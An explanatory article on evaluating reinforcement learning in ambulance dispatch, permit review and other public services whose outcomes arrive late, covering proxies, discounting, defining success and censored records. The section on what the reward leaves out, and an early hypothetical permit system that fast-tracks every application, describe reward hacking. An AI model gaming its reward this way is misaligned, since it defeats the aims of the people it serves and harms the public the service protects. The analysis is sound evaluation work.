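# Evaluating reinforcement learning in public services when outcomes arrive late

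## What the systems decide and why their results arrive late

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns from the results of earlier decisions which action to take in each situation. Engineers have used it to steer robots, play board games and set motorway speed limits. Public services make similar decisions. A dispatcher picks an ambulance for a call, a building office picks plans to examine closely, and a tax authority picks returns to audit. Each then makes its next choice with whatever resources remain. A system that learned from results could in principle choose better than a fixed rule.

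The results of these decisions are hard to measure. It takes weeks after the call to learn whether a patient survived, and a fault in a building may appear years after the permit is issued. Some results are never recorded, and others have causes unrelated to the decision. Evaluators must therefore judge such a system before much of the evidence is available.

### Two hypothetical cases

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the dispatch case, a city has 20 ambulances, and a learning system chooses which one to send to each call. The system scores a point when the crew arrives within eight minutes. But the city runs ambulances to keep people alive, so it wants to know whether the patient is alive 30 days later.

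In the permit case, an office receives 10,000 building applications a year, and a learning system sends each one to a fast track or to full review. The system scores well when the applicant gets a quick decision, but the office exists to prevent serious defects in finished buildings, here defined as those that appear within ten years.

The score is the *reward*, the number that the system learns to maximise. Survival and sound buildings are *outcomes*, the results that the public service exists to achieve. A system can earn a high reward and still produce bad outcomes. A permit system designed only to maximise its reward would fast-track every application, including the one with the bad foundations. Arrival within eight minutes is a better reward because it is somewhat related to survival. It is a *proxy*, an early measure used in place of the late outcome.

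### States, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning describes a decision problem with a few standard parts. The *state* is the situation at the moment of choice: in the dispatch case, where the 20 ambulances are, which of them are free, and which calls are waiting. An *action* is one of the available choices, such as sending ambulance 7. The action brings a reward and also changes the state, since ambulance 7 is now busy and its district has no cover. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action to take in each state. (The word has nothing to do here with government policy.)

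Because today's action shapes tomorrow's choices, the system has to look beyond the immediate reward. The usual way is to add up all future rewards and give less weight to those further off. Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, a survey of learning algorithms in law and public policy, write the quantity to maximise as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

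Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ is the starting state, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that comes $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

The discount factor can make a late outcome count for almost nothing. Suppose the dispatch system takes one step a minute and its designer sets $\gamma$ at 0.99. A reward eight minutes away keeps 92% of its value. Survival at 30 days is 43,200 steps away and keeps less than $10^{-188}$ of its value, so it would have practically no influence on which ambulance the system sends. With yearly steps and a factor of 0.95, as might suit the permit case, a defect in year ten still counts for 60% as much as a defect today. A designer can avoid the problem by crediting the outcome to the original decision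 without discounting for the wait, but this requires knowing which decision to credit.

A simpler model, the *bandit*, leaves out the changing state. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must find the good ones by playing, and a pull on one machine does not change the others. In a *contextual* bandit, the system also sees some features of each option before it chooses. The permit case is close to this because fast-tracking one application does not change the next applicant's plans. The fit is imperfect, though, because full reviews occupy examiners, and a backlog of reviews is a state. Henderson and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from public works, in which an agency choosing which structures to inspect this year can use a bandit, but one planning maintenance over many years needs reinforcement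 learning because a repair now changes the structure's later condition.

The standard measure of a bandit's performance is *regret*, the reward that the best possible choices would have earned minus the reward the system did earn. In symbols,

$$\text{regret}(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[B_k - G_k\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of periods so far, $G_k$ is the total reward from the options the system picked in period $k$, and $B_k$ is the total from the best set it could have picked. If an agency can afford 100 bridge inspections and finds 40 bridges in need of repair, where the best 100 choices would have found 70, its regret for the year is 30 (the figures are invented). Outside a simulation the agency cannot compute this number, because it never learns what the uninspected bridges would have shown. It can only keep regret down by dividing its effort between options that have paid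 off before and options it knows little about. Specialists call this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

### Late rewards, late observations and late actions

Engineers use the word "delay" for several different problems, which have different remedies. In *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, Liotet (2023) distinguishes between rewards that arrive late, states that the system observes late, and actions that take effect late. All three could occur in the dispatch case. Survival results arrive after 30 days, the control room's map may show where the ambulances were a minute ago, and a crew may need ninety seconds to get moving after the order.

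Late observation and late execution have a common remedy. The system combines the last state it saw with every order it has issued since, and treats the combination as its current state. Liotet recounts earlier proofs that this turns the problem back into an ordinary one, and that constant observation and execution delays can be added together. However, the number of states grows quickly. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a delay of $\Delta$ steps, the system must handle $|S| \times |A|^{\Delta}$ states. With 20 ambulances to choose from and three orders outstanding, that is 8,000 times as many as before. Liotet also proves that a longer delay of this sort lowers the best result that any policy can reach.

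A late reward does less damage at the moment of choice, because the system still sees the current situation and its orders still take effect. Liotet judges that late rewards usually slow an algorithm's learning without changing its final performance. That is reasonable for a robot in a laboratory, where conditions stay the same, but much less reassuring for a public office. In the permit case, the office will have decided about 100,000 applications before the first year's buildings complete their ten-year record. By then the building code, the materials and the applicants may all have changed, so what the system learns may no longer apply.

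Late rewards are also easy to confuse with sparse ones. In chess, nobody can sensibly score a single move, so the player gets one reward at the end of the game for all the moves together. In the dispatch case, each patient has a separate result, but it takes a month to arrive. Sparse rewards mostly make exploration difficult, because the system must find a good sequence by chance before it learns anything. With late rewards, the practical question is whether each result is still labelled with its decision when it arrives. Liotet calls delays without such a label anonymous, as when a hospital record has no ambulance call number.

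### The argument of "Beyond Ads"

Much of the practical success of bandits has come in online advertising, which is close to an ideal setting for them. The advertiser shows a banner, learns almost at once whether the user clicked, and repeats this for an enormous number of users. Clicks can be counted objectively, and a wrong guess does almost no harm. Henderson and colleagues call the use of such methods in government without modification the "advertisement fallacy", and they say agencies also commit it when they buy ready-made systems.

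Henderson and colleagues' plainest objection is that an agency rarely sees the result of one decision before it has to make the next, so it decides in batches on old information. Their example is the Controladoria Geral da União, the Brazilian federal body that audits local governments for corruption. Other researchers had estimated that a machine-learned selection would catch nearly twice as much corruption as the random selection the agency was using. But an audit can take years, and the agency must choose all of next year's audits before it has results from any of them. Audits of small municipalities also finish sooner than audits of large ones, so the results available at any date over-represent small places. Henderson and colleagues point out that existing algorithms for delayed feedback assumed the delay was unrelated to what was being audited. The permit case would have the same problem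 if a leaking garage roof was discovered in its first winter but a weak frame in a tower block took eight years to discover.

The feedback is also noisy because people produce it. Two health inspectors can give the same restaurant very different scores. If facility $i$ has a true level of violations $r_i$, the system receives only $r_i + \xi_j$, where $\xi_j$ is the error specific to inspector $j$. A system that treats these scores as accurate will send more inspections to wherever the inspectors are strictest, and it will appear to succeed because strict inspectors keep finding violations. Henderson and colleagues would not use such systems for inspections until they can identify and correct for these differences between inspectors.

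Another task is validation, which means showing before and during use that the system does what its owner wants. An agency would like to validate the system from its records, but those records come from decisions made in a different way, the cases are often few, and researchers still disputed in 2021 how to calculate reliable margins of error for the results. Law can make the requirement exact. For estimates of improper payments, US federal guidelines from 2018 recommended a margin of error of 3 percentage points or less at 95% confidence.

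*Beyond Ads* lists further obstacles. Agencies have several aims at once, conditions change, and data are scarce. An algorithm that selects whom to inspect also determines its own future training data, and may keep selecting the same places indefinitely. Both the accuracy of a decision and the reasons for it can matter legally. The survey also warns of a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had died less often because doctors had treated them faster.

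*Beyond Ads* does not argue against using these methods. Henderson and colleagues observe that many agencies already make sequential decisions of this kind informally and without examining them, and that writing the procedure down opens its biases to inspection. They also see a benefit in exploration: when an agency decides some cases by chance, it can compare them with the rest and measure the effect of the decision. However, the survey contains no experiment in which an agency tried an advertising method and it failed. It shows that the assumptions do not match, but not how much harm the mismatch does in any one service. The harm could be small for decisions whose results come back within the day.

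Later work has addressed parts of the list. Liotet reviews many methods for late observation and late execution, including delays of random length. The delays in that literature are short, however, reaching at most 63 time steps in a study of fluid flow, and in 2023 he knew of no work in reinforcement learning where the length of the delay depended on the state or the action. That dependence is the difficulty in the Brazilian audits. Validation has progressed more visibly, because researchers have since measured learned systems in public services, including on a motorway in Tennessee and in two Swedish dispatch centres, although neither of these two efforts deals with inspectors who disagree.

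### What public bodies run in late 2026

Nobody appears to have documented a public ambulance service that dispatches ambulances using a policy learned through reinforcement learning. The best evidence is *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, found by searching six databases. Eleven of the studies concerned recognising what was wrong with the patient, five supported dispatch decisions, and none used reinforcement learning. The reviewers conclude that AI "remains far from routine implementation" in emergency medical practice.

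The review could have missed systems in use, so the most anyone can claim is that none has been documented. Lee and colleagues excluded conference papers and preprints, where computer scientists publish much of their work, and a service can use a system without publishing anything. According to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026), Seattle's fire department analysed medical emergency calls with AI for more than two years before the public heard of it.

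Other kinds of AI are common in control rooms. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, but this figure combines centres that use it daily with those that are merely interested. The staff who responded wanted to start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that the city's centre uses software to train operators and check recordings of their calls, but not during live calls.

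Two news articles describe systems closer to ambulance dispatch. United Hatzalah, a volunteer service in Israel, stations ambulances where software forecasts the next emergency, according to i24NEWS's *United Hatzalah deploys AI-powered ambulance network to predict medical emergencies*. In Khaleej Times' *'Invisible' AI saves lives in Abu Dhabi* (2026), the head of the company Presight says that its system helps choose which hospital an ambulance takes a patient to. Both articles rely on claims by people who run or sell the systems, and neither explains how the software learns. Forecasting where calls will come from is also a different task from learning which ambulance to send.

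The closest comparison to the dispatch case with good evidence is a randomised trial in Uppsala and Västmanland, Sweden, reported in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026). It covered situations in which two or more low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. In a randomly chosen half of these situations, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk, though the dispatcher could overrule it. The trial judged which patient was sickest using an early-warning score based on the crew's first measurements. The ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it, compared with an expected 55.7% if patients were picked at random.

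The gain is modest and statistically fragile. Spangler and colleagues say that a different random seed in the step that fills in missing measurements could make the result non-significant. The tool uses past records to predict how ill each patient is, which is not reinforcement learning. It learned from new data only when the researchers retrained it, twice in nearly four years. It does not estimate how much an early ambulance would help the patient, or what sending one would leave for the next caller. The trial avoided the problem of late outcomes by using the early-warning score, which is available as soon as the crew arrives but measures how sick the patient was rather than whether the ambulance helped.

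*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning system that began setting speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville in March 2024. Every 30 seconds, each of 67 roadside controllers uses radar readings of traffic speed and density to set a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour. The system made about 35 million of these decisions in six months. The controllers share a policy they learned in a traffic simulator. Before the system went live, engineers added hard constraints, such as a maximum drop of 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next, and safety rules that overrode the policy about 2% of the time.

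Traffic control is much easier to evaluate than ambulances or building permits, because a sensor shows within minutes whether the queue is growing. But the reward still doesn't measure the outcome that matters most to the public, which is crashes. It combines smooth slowing, free flow and speed limits that match the congestion, all of which the simulator can compute immediately, whereas crashes are rare. Zhang and colleagues report a crash rate 26% lower than before, but they call the data preliminary. The figure also compares one year with another on the same road, so it includes the effect of anything else that changed between those years.

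The Indian non-profit ARMMAN has used SAHELI, a scheduling system based on a type of bandit algorithm, to choose which mothers in its mMitra health programme its staff should phone.

### Drafting tools for permits

Permit processing has no review like that of Lee and colleagues, so we can't rule out that an office somewhere sorts applications with a learned policy. Recent American work on AI in federal permitting instead gives staff language models, programs that read and write text, to help with the paperwork.

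The US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked with OpenAI on tools that help draft reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. The law requires federal agencies to study and document the environmental effects of projects such as bridges, power plants and transmission lines before approving them. The partners worked with 19 specialists in these reviews to build a test of 102 drafting tasks, drawn from the documents of 18 agencies. The program had to read long technical reports, check facts across them and write a section of the review, and the drafts were scored from 1 to 5. OpenAI (2026) reports that the specialists saw potential savings of 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time.

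This is a company's account of its own product, though it is fairly candid about limits. The tasks were well specified and came with the relevant documents, unlike much real permitting work, and the models may fail to notice an outdated source unless told to look. OpenAI also states that the test leaves out the discretion involved in a real permitting decision. The permit case is entirely about that discretion, because a permitting policy decides which applications get a full review, while a drafting tool only helps an official write one up. Reinforcement learning may well have been used to train the language model, but the reward would then have depended on the quality of its answers, not on how any building turned out. An expert can assess a draft in an afternoon, but the permit office would have to wait ten years to learn the results of its decisions.

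The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Permitting Tech Plays* describes similar aids: a service that answers staff questions about new court rulings, a checker that looks for gaps in documents, and software that carries legal changes into every open file. It also suggests that the checker could use past cases to score how likely each document is to draw a lawsuit. According to the Center, opponents sue over 30% of projects with a full environmental impact statement, and rulings against a project often take 24 months or more. The checker would therefore have to learn from results that arrive years after a document is written. If an agency used the scores to decide which projects to examine more closely, the drafting aid would become a permitting policy.

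## Stating what counts as success, and by when

An agency that lets software sort its cases can track many measures, such as waiting times, complaints, appeals and costs, and some will improve by luck. If an evaluator checks 20 unrelated measures of a policy that changes nothing, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show an apparent effect. An evaluator who chooses the measure after seeing the results can therefore often report success for a policy that had no effect.

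Before anyone reads the data, evaluators should write down what the evaluation will estimate. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in 2025, advises departments to start thinking about evaluation as early as possible when designing an AI project.

### The difference between two policy values

A usable statement names the new policy, the existing practice it would replace, the population, the outcome and the period. The evaluator can then define a *policy value*, the average outcome that would follow if the service used a given policy for that population and period. The target of the evaluation is the difference between two such values:

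$$\Delta = V(\pi_{\text{new}}) - V(\pi_{\text{old}}), \qquad V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(\pi)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases and $Y_i(\pi)$ is the outcome of case $i$ when policy $\pi$ runs the whole service. In the dispatch example, $Y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ is alive after 30 days and 0 otherwise. If 940 of every 1,000 patients would survive under existing practice and 944 under the new policy (invented figures), $\Delta$ is 0.004, or four more survivors per 1,000 patients. The formula resembles the earlier one for $V^{\pi}(s)$, but it averages outcomes instead of adding up discounted rewards.

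The policy being evaluated includes what people do with the system's advice, so if dispatchers are allowed to overrule it, the evaluation should include their overrides. If the system keeps learning, the statement of success must also specify whether it covers one frozen version or the whole process of updating.

The choice of comparison can change the size of the result. In the Swedish dispatch trial, the tool did 12.6 percentage points better than picking at random, but only 5.8 points better than the dispatchers alone. A service needs the smaller figure, and the Government Analysis Function's *New guidance on evaluating the impact of AI interventions* likewise calls for comparing AI systems with the status quo.

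The population should consist of cases as they stood before the decision. If the permit office counted only finished buildings, it would leave out projects that owners abandoned during a long review, and it would no longer be comparing the two policies on the same applications. The period covers the months in which the office makes decisions and the time it then waits for each result.

### How far ahead the system looks

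The system has its own time limit, called the *horizon*, which is how far into the future it counts the consequences of an action. Consequences beyond the horizon don't affect what it learns. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, points out that designers must choose this limit, often without any precedent.

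Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid obstacles. With too short a horizon, it may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. With too long a horizon, it may learn to drive far below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for busy junctions miles ahead. That could lead to road rage and accidents. They conclude that the right length for a horizon depends on the activity.

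This is a thought experiment, and the crawling car arguably has a faulty reward as well, since it counts fuel but ignores the drivers stuck behind. The braking car is closer to the permit case. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) note that researchers in a laboratory may adjust the horizon until the behaviour looks right. In real use, they argue, the choice of horizon burdens other people. In the permit case, a short horizon burdens the people who own the building in year ten.

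A discount factor has much the same effect as a horizon, except that the weight fades gradually. Suppose the permit system works in monthly steps, so that a defect ten years after the decision is 120 steps away:

$$0.99^{120} \approx 0.30, \qquad 0.95^{120} \approx 0.002$$

With monthly steps, a defect that appears after ten years keeps about 30% of its weight at a discount factor of 0.99, and about 0.2% at 0.95. With yearly steps, it keeps about 60% at 0.95, so a discount factor means little unless the designer also states the length of a step.

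Discounting can reverse a decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that fast-tracking an application saves 1 unit of cost now but raises the chance of a defect in year ten by 2 percentage points, and that the defect would cost 100 units. The expected late cost is 2 units, so full review is better without discounting. A system with monthly discount factor $\gamma$ chooses the fast track whenever $1 > 2\gamma^{120}$. The discounted late cost is 0.60 at a factor of 0.99 and 0.004 at 0.95. Both are below the saving of 1, so the system chooses the fast track in either case.

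### The discount for training and the discount for the public

Engineers discount future rewards for two practical reasons. A discount factor below 1 keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. It also gives less weight to distant rewards, which depend on many later events and make learning erratic. Neither reason has anything to do with how much a foundation that cracks in ten years matters to the public.

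Governments also discount, but they publish their reasons. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), part of the UK's guidance on judging public projects, sets a yearly rate of 3.5%. Half a percentage point is for society's impatience and one point is for the risk of unforeseen catastrophe. The other two points are included because people are expected to be richer later and so gain less from an extra pound. For effects on life and health, the Treasury uses 1.5%, leaving out those two points because an extra year of life is worth no less to a richer person. In November 2026 the government lowered the headline rate to 3%, according to the University of York (2026), whose professor Mark Freeman co-led the review behind the change.

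| Discounting method | Equivalent yearly rate | Weight left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly factor of 0.95 | 85% | 0.2% |
| Monthly factor of 0.99 | 12.8% | 30% |
| UK headline rate before November 2026 | 3.5% | 71% |
| UK headline rate from November 2026 | 3% | 74% |
| UK health rate in the February 2026 guidance | 1.5% | 86% |

At 3%, the late cost in the permit example counts as 1.49 units, and full review is the better choice. An office that claimed a monthly factor of 0.95 reflected the public interest would have to accept about 470 defects ten years from now to avoid one today. A designer may still train with 0.95 if the resulting policy turns out well, but the evaluator should judge that policy with the public rate. Discounting at this rate hardly affects 30-day survival, because 3% a year removes less than 0.3% of the outcome's weight over 30 days.

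*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review, recommended that public bodies should not set their own discount rates, and that the rate should reflect only timing and risk. Other considerations would go into the estimated benefits and costs, so a permit office worried about fairness between neighbourhoods would not adjust the discount rate. For projects that affect several generations, the review also proposed showing the undiscounted benefits and costs over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A permit office could likewise show the number of defects in each year after completion.

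### What the reward leaves out

Even a long horizon does not improve safety if the reward never counts defects. Gilbert and colleagues describe two common reasons for changing a reward. Designers may be unable to define good behaviour and so reward something measurable instead, or the true reward may be too sparse for the system to learn from. Either change can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the system does exactly what the reward specifies, but in a way nobody wanted.

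Designers can check a reward with an ablation study, removing one part at a time and observing how the system's behaviour changes. For a permit system, they could remove the bonus for quick decisions, retrain the system and see how many applications move to full review. This can show that one part of the reward dominates. However, several rewards may work equally well technically but reflect different ideas of what the office is for. Gilbert and colleagues therefore consider the choice of reward to be often a public policy decision. They also want designers to measure behaviour that the reward does not include.

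They also analyse two other design choices. The first, *pruning information*, means limiting what the system can observe or do, which makes learning easier. They fear that if such a system comes to dominate a field, public agencies may reorganise the field to suit it, which they call regulatory capture. In the permit case, the office might stop asking for soil surveys because the software cannot read them. The second is training several learning systems together. This risks Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once others respond to it strategically. Architects could cause the same problem without any software if they learned which drawings get the fast track.

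Gilbert and colleagues argue mostly from hypothetical systems and known problems in social media and finance, so they don't estimate how often these failures occur. Their paper is more useful as a list of choices that a designer should explain, which is also the purpose of the Reward Reports in its title.

### When aims conflict

A public service usually wants several things at once. The US Internal Revenue Service audits between 0.5% and 1.1% of individual tax returns a year, as Henderson and colleagues recount. It wants to recover money, which favours auditing suspicious returns, but it must also estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall, which requires audits of ordinary returns too. They write the problem in two ways. One is a weighted sum:

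$$\min \left( \text{regret}(T) + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{T} \left|\hat{\mu}_k - \mu_k\right| \right)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the true average correction to a tax return in year $k$, $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the agency's estimate of it, and $\alpha$ is the weight on accuracy. The other treats accuracy as a constraint:

$$\max \ \text{reward}(T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\left|\mathbb{E}[\hat{\mu}_k] - \mu_k\right|}{\mu_k} \le \beta, \quad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_k) \le \kappa$$

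The agency now recovers as much as it can while keeping the bias of its estimate within $\beta$ and the variance within $\kappa$.

A weighted sum gives a learning system the single number it needs and makes the tradeoff explicit. Suppose a new permit policy saves 20 days on each of 10,000 applications but allows 30 more serious defects (again invented figures). If one defect is as bad as 5,000 days of waiting, the 200,000 days saved outweigh the defects, which count as 150,000 days. If one defect is as bad as 10,000 days, the defects count as 300,000 days and the policy fails. The result depends on how many days one defect counts for, which many officials would rather not state. Whatever fixed number they choose, a large enough time saving can outweigh any number of defects.

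A constraint prevents speed from making up for additional defects. If the office permits at most ten, a policy that causes eleven fails however fast it is. Constraints suit legal minimums and safety limits, but this one treats ten additional defects as no worse than none. Henderson and colleagues also caution that some algorithms satisfy a constraint only on average, which may not be good enough for sensitive public decisions.

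Separate reporting avoids both the exchange rate and the cut-off. The evaluator shows speed, safety, equity and cost side by side, and can still reject any policy that does worse than another on every measure. British practice has moved this way. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book changes to drive investment in all parts of UK*, the guidance changed in February 2026 so that decisions no longer rest solely on single figures such as benefit-cost ratios. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* describes new summary tables that put the full range of impacts together. But each reader then weighs the figures privately, and a supporter of the policy can quote the most favourable one. A learning system also cannot train on such a table, so separate reporting works only for evaluation.

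Any of these schemes needs a separate criterion for equity because an average can hide unequal results. If a dispatch policy saves 80 more patients in the city centre but loses 40 more in the outskirts, the city gains 40 lives overall while the outskirts have a worse ambulance service. A council could give deaths in the outskirts extra weight, require that no district's survival rate falls, or publish the results by district and debate them.

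The choice of what counts as success belongs to whoever is legally responsible for the service, which is rarely the engineer or the supplier. Higher authorities set some limits, such as the federal margin of error for improper payments. Others are for elected officials to decide. In the British discount review, experts made 23 recommendations, and ministers accepted 15 in full and five in part. An evaluator can calculate what each weight or limit would imply, and should record who chose it and when.

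### Results that waiting does not settle

Some outcomes stay in dispute after all the data have arrived. A neighbour, a developer and a fire officer may read the same permit file and disagree about whether the office decided well because they want different things. Collecting more of their opinions would not resolve this, although more inspections would bring the average closer to the truth when the problem is inconsistent inspectors.

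Agencies can easily hide such a dispute by treating an official's decision as the outcome. The US Social Security Administration uses software to find disability claims that are likely to succeed, so that staff can process them quickly. Correctly predicting that an adjudicator will approve a claim doesn't show that the adjudicator should approve it. Henderson and colleagues also list questions a court might ask about the reasons for a decision, including whether the system relied on forbidden factors or ignored required ones. A permit could therefore lead to a sound building and still be unlawful. Defining the outcome as serious defects makes the permit case measurable, but it leaves out much of what people argue about at planning meetings.

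Prevention is hard to evaluate for a different reason. If an examiner spots a weak foundation and the architect corrects it, the building stands for ten years with the same record as one whose plans were sound from the start. Another example from Henderson and colleagues, wildfire prevention, has the same problem. The US Department of the Interior clears brush and sets controlled fires, but it can check the effect directly only where a wildfire later reaches the treated land. Researchers who wanted to train a system for this work therefore used a simulation and a substitute reward.

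Prevented harm can show up as a difference between groups. If 1,000 reviewed buildings develop 10 defects and 1,000 comparable fast-tracked buildings develop 25, review prevented about 15 defects. Inspecting individual files would not reveal which buildings avoided a defect because of review, which is one reason to define success as a difference between policy values.

### The two statements filled in

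The dates, limits and decision-makers below are invented.

| | Dispatch case | Permit case |
|---|---|---|
| New policy | The system's version of 1 January 2028, with no further learning that year and with dispatchers free to overrule it | The system's version of 1 January 2028, with no further learning that year and with examiners free to overrule it |
| Existing practice | Dispatchers choose ambulances with their present software | Examiners choose which applications get full review |
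| Population | Every patient in the city for whom someone requests an emergency ambulance in 2028 | All 10,000 applications that arrive in 2028, including projects that nobody builds |
| Outcome | The patient is alive 30 days after the call | The building has at least one serious defect within ten years of completion, in the judgement of engineers who do not know which track it took |
| Period | Calls from January to December 2028, with the last result due on 30 January 2029 | Applications from 2028, with the last results due in 2041 if construction takes up to three years |
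| Quantity to estimate | Survivors per 1,000 patients under the new policy, minus survivors per 1,000 under existing practice | Buildings with serious defects per 10,000 applications under the new policy, minus the same figure under existing practice |
| Discounting | None | None for the count of defects; the national public rate for repair costs |
| Other aims | Constraint: survival must not fall in any district. Separate reporting: response times and cost per call | Constraint: at most ten more buildings with serious defects per 10,000 applications. Separate reporting: days to a decision, cost, number of buildings completed, and defects by neighbourhood |
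| Who chose the limits | The city council, on the advice of the ambulance service's medical director | The city council, on the advice of its chief building officer |

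## Recording outcomes that are late, missing or unreliable

The last ten-year results for the 2028 permit applications are due in 2041. Until then, the office's database will hold buildings with known defects, buildings that have passed ten years, and many more that are too new to judge. How much an evaluator can learn from the database depends on what staff record from the day of the decision onward.

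### What to write down

Facts about the decision itself are the easiest to lose. The office should save each application as it stood when the system scored it, because architects amend their plans. It should also save the policy version, the track the system recommended and the track the examiner chose.

If the system makes some choices by chance, the log should include the *propensity*, the probability with which the system chose the action it took. For example, if a system randomly sends 90% of small house extensions to the fast track and the rest to full review, an extension sent to full review has a propensity of 0.1. Evaluators later use these probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have performed. If nobody saved the probabilities, evaluators can only guess at them.

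The outcome needs more than a yes or no:

| What the permit office records | Why the evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| Application number, copied into every later inspection and repair record | To connect a defect to the decision |
| Completion date and date of the latest check | To know how long the building has gone without a serious defect |
| Date of the last clean check and date of discovery | To bracket the time when a defect appeared |
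| Inspector, and reason for the visit | To compare inspectors, and to separate routine visits from complaints |
| Status: defect, ten years completed, still under observation, never built, demolished, or lost from view | To interpret a blank in the defect column |
| Date when staff entered each result | To reconstruct what the office knew at any earlier date |

The status matters most because a blank in the defect column could belong to a building that has lasted ten years or to one finished last month. Statisticians call a case *censored* if its outcome has not yet appeared when they read the data.

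The dispatch case needs a similar log, with the call number copied into the hospital record. Missing links between the two records are unlikely to be random. A crew may never learn an unconscious patient's name, so a city that counted only matched records could leave out some of its sickest patients and overstate survival.

### How the worse track can look better

Suppose that 4% of fast-tracked buildings develop a serious defect within ten years, against 3% of fully reviewed ones (all the permit figures in this section are invented). The fast-tracked buildings are two years old, and 20% of their defects have appeared. The fully reviewed buildings are eight years old, and 90% of theirs have appeared. The office's records then give these rates:

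$$\text{fast track: } 4\% \times 0.20 = 0.8\%, \qquad \text{full review: } 3\% \times 0.90 = 2.7\%$$

On these figures the fast track looks more than three times as safe, although it is the worse track. A learning system that counted every open case as a sound building would send more applications to the fast track. The new cases would keep the average fast-tracked building young and the track's raw defect rate low, so the mistake could sustain itself for years.

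The evaluator can correct for *maturation*, the passage of enough time for an outcome to appear, by dividing each raw rate by the share of defects that should have appeared by that age. Dividing 0.8% by 0.20 gives the true rate of 4%, and dividing 2.7% by 0.90 gives the true rate of 3%.

These shares come from the *delay distribution*, which describes how long defects take to appear. An evaluator who estimates it from the defects on file for young buildings will underestimate the delays, because every defect recorded in a two-year-old building appeared in less than two years. A safer method is to use buildings that have completed ten years and count the share of their defects that had appeared by each age. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard statistical method, can use younger buildings as well. For each year of age, it calculates the share of defect-free buildings still under observation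 that got through the year without a defect. Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the chance of reaching that age without a defect.

Correcting for maturation also magnifies chance variation. If the 0.8% represents 40 defects in 5,000 buildings, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55% to 1.05%. Dividing both ends by 0.20 gives a range of 2.8% to 5.2%, which includes the 3% for full review. This range assumes that the 20% is exact.

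The 20% may be badly wrong. A new fast track has no ten-year-old buildings, so the office would have to use the delay distribution from full review. But examiners may be better at catching some faults than others, and the defects that the fast track misses may appear earlier or later than other defects. The true ten-year rate is 4% in each row below.

| Share of fast-track defects that have really appeared by year two | Raw rate | Rate after dividing by the borrowed 20% |
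|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 40% | 1.6% | 8% |

In the top row, the corrected rate makes the fast track look safer than full review. That ranking is wrong if less than 15% of fast-track defects have actually appeared by year two.

The office could instead compare buildings from both tracks when they are two years old. If 20% of full-review defects also appear by then, the rates are 0.8% and 0.6%, and the ranking is right without any correction. But this comparison covers only early defects, and it fails at the same 15% threshold. The office cannot detect that failure from the buildings' first two years of records, so it has to wait or pay engineers to examine a random sample of young buildings for faults that have not yet caused trouble.

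### Weighting the cases with long records

Buildings within one track also have different ages, and some drop out of view. *Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting* lets the cases with long records stand in for similar cases with short ones. Let $L_i$ be the time from completion to the first serious defect in building $i$, and $C_i$ the time at which observation of it ends. The file contains only the earlier of the two, $T_i = \min(L_i, C_i)$, and a note of which it was. The estimated share of buildings still sound at age $t$ is

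$$\hat{S}(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbb{I}\{T_i > t\}}{\hat{G}(t \mid x_i, a_i)}$$

Here $\mathbb{I}\{T_i > t\}$ is 1 if the office knows that building $i$ was sound beyond age $t$, and 0 otherwise. $\hat{G}(t \mid x_i, a_i)$ is the estimated probability that observation lasts beyond $t$ for a building with features $x_i$ on track $a_i$. Suppose the office has 1,000 similar buildings, 250 have records longer than five years, and 240 of those are still sound. Each of the 240 counts as four buildings, so the estimate is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%.

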